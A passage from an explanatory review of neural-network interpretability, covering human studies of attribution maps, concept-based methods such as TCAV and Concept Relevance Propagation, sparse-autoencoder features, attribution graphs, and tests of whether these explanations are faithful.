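Maps did consistently help with one kind of image task, teaching people to recognise difficult categories. Learners who saw the maps as feedback during training later classified new pictures more accurately, even though the maps were no longer shown. A map shows learners which part of the image to compare, and they can then find the distinguishing feature themselves by looking at several examples.

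### Why better maps often made no difference

One would expect a more accurate method to help people more, but Müller concludes that the choice of method had surprisingly little influence. Her own counts are less clear than that. Among the 38 studies that used more than one version of attribution maps, 47% found differences between versions and 24% found none. (The rest didn't compare them.)

However, many of the differences come from a rather artificial task in which people have to name an object after seeing only the parts of the picture that a map ranks highest. In more realistic tasks, even badly distorted maps often had no effect. For instance, people who estimated ages from photographs of faces did equally well with normal and distorted maps. They could already see the wrinkles but had difficulty judging age from them.

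The quality of a map can only matter if the task depends on knowing the right location. In a simulated quality-control task, people found defects less well with misplaced highlights than with none. Choosing a chess move also depends on location. One kind of map helped experienced players, while two others made them play worse because the maps marked too many squares or too few. When Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the husky-or-wolf network's answers, location was all they needed to know, and Grad-CAM helped far more than the plain gradient.

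### When knowing where is enough

Müller's main conclusion is that maps help when people can tell which feature the model uses from the feature's location. For example, a map that highlights the background behind a wolf helps because anyone who looks there can see the snow. Maps for two similar foxes don't help when both highlight the ears, because the foxes differ in ear shape. A map can therefore be faithful, well placed and easy to read but still useless for predicting what the model will do.

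The condition fits the results well, but the reasoning risks being circular. Müller had to infer what each task required from its published description, which she acknowledges leaves room for interpretation. If we decide that knowing the place was enough for a task only after learning that the maps helped, the condition explains nothing. Colin and colleagues avoid this problem by directly measuring how similar the highlighted regions are, but only for three tasks.

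Müller's review also leaves out one kind of task in which the condition predicts a clear benefit. Research on visual inspection has long found that correct highlights help people find targets, such as a weapon in luggage. Müller excluded the studies that tested attribution maps on such tasks because they didn't separate the benefit of the maps from that of the AI's answer. Her bleak findings on image tasks may therefore understate how much maps help people search images.

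The quality of the studies varies widely. Müller excluded none for poor methods, and only 53% reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. At least 62% used laypeople, who may get less from a map than a radiologist or a developer. The studies also made different comparisons, and some of the reported benefits were only improvements over random guessing.

Most of the studies Müller found in a February 2024 literature search also used old types of image classifier, introduced around 2015, and Grad-CAM was the most common method. These studies don't show whether people can use the many maps that go with a single answer from a large vision-language model.

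Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model instead of a person in simulation tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a simulator can bypass the explanation. If it can predict the answer from the input alone, a high score doesn't show that the explanation helped. Even a simulator that did use the explanation might not make the same mistakes as a person, such as believing the answer "dog" because the heatmap covers the dog.

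## Can methods that name the feature supply what the maps leave out?

People who saw highlighted ears on both kinds of fox still didn't know which property of the ears the network had used. Concept-based methods try to provide this information by explaining an output with named or illustrated features inside the network, such as "stripes" or "red spot", instead of input locations alone. These methods work on activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next when the network processes an input.

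### A direction for "stripes"

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, starts from a concept that a person has chosen. Kim and colleagues, who developed it and also ran the caption experiment, would use these steps to find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score:

1. Collect pictures of striped things, perhaps 30 from an image search, and a set of random pictures.
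2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, v.
5. For each zebra photograph, measure how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move in that direction.

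The last step uses a derivative, as a gradient map does, but follows the direction of a concept instead of a single pixel:

sensitivity = (gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations) · v

Suppose the layer has two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, 1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If the gradient for another is (−2, 1), the sensitivity is −0.4, so moving towards "striped" would slightly lower the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity, so it is 0.8 if 160 of 200 are positive.

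Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They found that in two widely used classifiers, red mattered for fire engines and Siberian huskies mattered for dogsleds. One can also compare two related concepts, such as stripes and dots, by training the linear classifier to separate them.

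A TCAV score is therefore about feature content, and it applies to a whole class instead of one picture. But the user has to think of the concept first. Someone who doesn't suspect that a network relies on blur won't collect blurred pictures to test for it.

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, point out that the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. "Grass" and "dimples" could get the same score for "golf ball" even if one of them contributed far more. The score also doesn't explain a single prediction or show where the network found the concept. Their remedy is to bring back a map:

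concept map = ReLU(p₁F¹ + p₂F² + …)

This has the same form as Grad-CAM, with F¹, F² and so on as the feature maps, but the weights p come from the concept vector instead of the gradient of a class score. The map shows where the network detects dimples, whichever class it predicts. To estimate how much the dimples contributed to "golf ball", De Santis and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, then count only the attribution at places and in channels that match the concept.

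Two concepts in the same place can now get different contributions, which a single pixel map can't show. In an experiment where the right answer was known, De Santis and colleagues found that their scores matched it better than TCAV's did.

### Does the direction match its name?

A direction that separates striped pictures from random ones may represent something other than stripes that the striped pictures share. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how easily this happens with 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car", in a standard image classifier. They call the linear classifier that finds the direction a probe.

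They trained an ordinary probe for each concept on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. For "horse", they then collected pictures without horses that the probe wrongly classified as horse pictures. They used these as the positive examples for a second probe, whose training pictures contained no horses.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on new pictures, half of which contained the concept, and the second probes were right 74% of the time. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept.

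Part of this follows from the design. The first probe was trained on pictures of horses, and its scores determined the second probe's examples, so some of what it had learned could carry over. But the experiment shows that a probe can identify horses fairly accurately with a direction fitted entirely to pictures of other things. TCAV's repeated runs wouldn't catch the problem either. If most horse pictures contain grass, each run can learn the grass in much the same way and give a consistent score.

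People may also be less likely to check a direction they asked for. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that researchers usually examine concepts discovered by an algorithm, because someone has to work out what they are, but rarely question a direction that was named in advance. They recommend testing probes on harder examples and checking whether the direction responds to the part of the image that contains the concept.

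Even a useful direction can produce a misleading map. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) show a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The maps for "animal" and "person" highlighted the same region, although the picture contained no person. In a set of images of surfaces and materials, only about 40% of the patches labelled with a concept scored clearly higher than patches from images without it, even at the best layer.

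The highest-scoring patches were much more reliable, and most pictures that contained the concept had at least one of them. In a set of everyday photographs, detecting concepts from these patches alone gave an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly. Concept maps may therefore be better at showing that something is present than at marking its full extent.

### One map per channel

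Achtibat and colleagues start from what the network has learned instead of a concept a person has in mind. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation, splits an ordinary relevance map into separate maps for the network's internal channels, which are the feature maps of its filters.

The method builds on the usual rule for relevance propagation:

relevance passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j. Concept Relevance Propagation adds one operation, which sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero at a chosen layer before propagation continues down to the pixels.

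Suppose a network's score for a bird is 10, and three channels in a late layer have relevances of 5, 3 and 2. The method makes one map for each channel, and the values in each map sum to that channel's relevance. The ordinary map is the sum of these three maps, so the method separates features that the ordinary map hides by combining them.

A map for channel 10 still doesn't show what channel 10 detects. Achtibat and colleagues therefore find other pictures in which that channel was highly relevant to the prediction, and crop them to the parts that made it relevant. They choose by relevance instead of activation because a channel can activate strongly without affecting the prediction.

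For the Northern Flicker, the ordinary map highlighted the woodpecker's head, with its black eye and red stripe. The new maps showed two separate channels on the head, named "red spot" and "black eyes". The examples for "red spot" were all red, which suggests that colour mattered. That channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail. Two channels named "dots" covered the body, and another, for long dots and stripes, covered the wings.

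The dotted texture was the most relevant feature, even though the ordinary map highlighted the head. This is likely because the evidence from the body was spread over more pixels. For example, five units of relevance over 500 pixels average 0.01 per pixel, while three units over 30 pixels average 0.1, so the smaller contribution looks brighter. Adding up the relevance by channel corrects for this.

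The method can also show how channels that respond to the same object affect a prediction differently. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that respond to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while one for keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, the effects were almost reversed. From their activations alone, the channels would have seemed to have much the same effect.

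Concept Relevance Propagation shares the weaknesses of relevance propagation. Sixt and colleagues showed that some versions of relevance propagation lose information from the later layers as they work back toward the input. The channel totals may be more reliable than the maps that locate each channel in the picture, because the totals come from a late layer and have gone through fewer propagation steps.

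Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Groups of 25 crowd workers saw explanations from one of five methods and judged whether the border had affected each prediction. These are the rates for three of the methods:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
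|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People were significantly more accurate with Concept Relevance Propagation than with any other method. Those who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. Participants rated the explanations from Concept Relevance Propagation the least clear, below the fine-grained maps.

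This is good evidence that the method helps people, but limited evidence about feature content. An accurate ordinary map can reveal the border, just as it can reveal a watermark. The participants also knew which cue to look for. A blurred background or the ears of two similar foxes would have better tested whether people learned what the network detected.

### Concepts found by factorization

A single channel may respond to several things, and several channels may share one concept. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for combinations of channels instead. It cuts pictures of one class into crops, runs the crops through part of the network, and puts their activations in a table A with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to A:

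A ≈ U × W

Each row of W describes a concept as a combination of channels, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop.

Suppose there are two channels and three crops, with activations (4, 2), (1, 3) and (5, 5). One solution has the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 3). The first crop contains two units of the first concept, the second contains one unit of the second, and the third contains two units of the first and one of the second, because (4, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 5).

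A person then looks at the crops with the largest amount of each concept and decides what they have in common. To estimate a concept's importance, CRAFT varies the amounts and measures how the class score changes. It locates the concept by tracing its amount back to the pixels. If a concept seems to mix two things, the user can factorize again at an earlier layer.

Nobody has to suspect a cue in advance, which is an advantage over TCAV. But the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are the original channels, reproduce the three crops as well as the solution above does. A larger table can have many such solutions, so a good fit isn't enough to show that the network uses these particular concepts. De Santis and colleagues also warn that automatic methods often fail to extract concepts that matter to the task.

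*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming as well. It uses existing language and vision models to propose attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", and outline them in the pictures. It keeps the attributes that occur often and cover the object well, then fits a concept vector to each one. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several tests, including tests of faithfulness.

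However, this way of choosing concepts could hide a shortcut. Snow isn't part of a wolf, so a filter that favours attributes on the object would tend to remove it, even if the network relied on snow alone. Elisha and colleagues hope their approach will keep explanations from reflecting background artifacts, but someone checking a model may need to see those artifacts.

ConEx also measures a concept's influence by blanking out the region where it appears:

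influence = (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability before

If the concept is "yellow beak", blanking the region removes the beak's shape along with its colour. The test therefore measures the effect of the whole region, even though the concept's name is more specific.

### Features and attribution graphs in language models

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

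h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the amounts a at zero. Researchers call each direction a feature. One available autoencoder for a layer of GPT-2 Small has 32,768 features. To name a feature, a person or another language model usually reads the passages in which it is most active.

The attribution formulas then work on features as they did on tokens. Gradient times input, for example, becomes aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ, which scores a feature such as "praise" instead of the word "brilliant".

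In 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs that connect features across a whole network. To make one, its researchers replace part of the model with a network of sparse features that is easier to interpret. They then trace how much each feature active on a given prompt contributes to later features and to the output, keeping the attention weights fixed at the values they had for that prompt.

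In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A token map could highlight "capital" and "Dallas" whether the model first identified the state or had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph included features that the researchers labelled "Texas" on the path to the answer "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it had used the state.

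This goes further than CAGE, which chains together only the steps the model writes down. But the graph describes the replacement network, which doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, so the researchers have to confirm it by intervening on the original model. The graph also holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

### Interpretable features in random networks

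The randomization tests of 2018 compared maps from trained and untrained networks, and researchers have since made the same comparison for features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features even from language models with random weights.

This is possible because text contains patterns before any network processes it. Suppose a random network turns each word into its own scrambled list of numbers. An autoencoder could learn a feature that is active only on "Tuesday", and the label "Tuesday" would be correct even though the network had learned nothing about days. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something, though the result doesn't make the features of a trained model meaningless.

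*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* places this result among similar failures of other methods. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis still found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run a large number of statistical tests without correcting for how many there were. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can go wrong:

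- **Estimation error:** the explanation changes with the random seed, the data or the settings, or comes from many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. A straight direction, for example, can't represent a concept that the network encodes in a curved way.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the two factorizations of the same table.
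- **Mismatch:** the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another. A probe may show that the activations contain information about stripes, which doesn't establish that the network uses it.

According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" both predict every output correctly. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "only B matters". Setting B to 1 instead rules out "only A matters".

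For errors that come from the network's structure or its input, the paper recommends a test against random networks. Researchers apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and count how often a copy scores at least as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small test can reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

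Probes of BERT, the language model in the film-review experiments, could tell positive from negative reviews much better than chance at every layer. But the trained model did not do significantly better than 100 random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

The other layers can still contain information about grammar, because much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words and survives a pass through random layers. The useful measure is therefore how much information the trained model adds. In a test with place names, the final layers of a small language model added information about location beyond what the word vectors and random layers provided.

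The paper acknowledges that passing this test is only a first step. A feature labelled "Texas" could be much stronger in a trained model than in any random copy and still respond to cowboys as well as the state.

### Do the scores predict what a feature does?

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attribution scores for autoencoder features predict the effects of changing those features. Using film reviews, GPT-2 Small and the autoencoder with 32,768 features, they trained small classifiers to recognise positive reviews from the features, then computed scores with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

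To measure a feature's real effect, they changed its activation inside GPT-2 and recorded how this affected

logit of "wonderful" − logit of "awful"

On the more complex of the two classifiers, the three methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the real effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. None predicted whether strengthening a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful", though scores for individual reviews did better on direction than averages over all the reviews. As with pixel maps, agreement between methods did not guarantee that they were right about the model.

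The comparison is slightly unfair to the attribution methods, because their scores explain the small classifier while the interventions measure GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this deliberately, since people usually want to know about the language model. But if the two models use the features differently, a score can be faithful to the classifier and wrong about GPT-2. The mismatch that *Dead Salmons* describes may therefore account for part of the result.

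They also made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two known changes. In some pairs, they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. In others, they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment. They then checked whether the scores ranked the features that had changed above features that hadn't. An AUROC, or AUC, of 0.5 is what chance would give:

| Change | AUROC for SHAP | Correlation with the features' real effects |
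|---|---|---|
| Sentiment added | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 0.254 |

The scores worked well for detecting added sentiment, but barely beat chance when the sentiment had been deleted. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the change had usually affected the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion slightly changes many features, none of which stands out. Image maps had a similar weakness when the evidence was the absence of a watermark.

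The study covers one task and one layer of a small, old model, and some of its correlations depended on which features the researchers sampled. It shows why researchers need to test the attribution graphs by intervention, even when the labels look sensible. It doesn't establish whether those graphs are accurate, because they use a different method on much larger models.

### Testing the feature and testing its name

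Unlike saliency maps, concept-based methods yield claims about content that an experiment can contradict. For example, Achtibat and colleagues studied a network that recognises safes. A saliency map highlighted a band across the middle of a picture, which contained a faint watermark. They identified the 20 channels most responsible for that region and set them to zero one after another. The network became less confident, but its answer didn't depend on the watermark, so it must have used other evidence too.

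They then searched for other pictures in which one of these channels mattered, and found that the network also used watermarks to recognise whistles, mops and can openers, among other things. A map of the safe could not have revealed that. The watermarks were hard to see, so people had probably missed them when they checked the data.

But naming the channel was harder than finding it. The pictures that most strongly activated the channels suggested "white strokes", while the pictures in which they were most relevant suggested "written characters". The channel that revealed the shortcut for mops and whistles also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. "Watermark" would therefore have been a poor name, and deleting the channel to remove the shortcut might have made the network worse at recognising pumas.

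Setting a channel to zero tests whether it matters, but not whether its name is right. The test can also mislead, because another part of the network may make up for the missing channel, as B could replace A in the two-unit example. Testing the name requires changing the input. If "red spot" is the right name for the Northern Flicker's channel 10, turning the stripe on the bird's head grey should stop the channel from activating, while changing the stripe's shape should not. Achtibat and colleagues chose the name by looking at examples, and they describe it as their subjective understanding.
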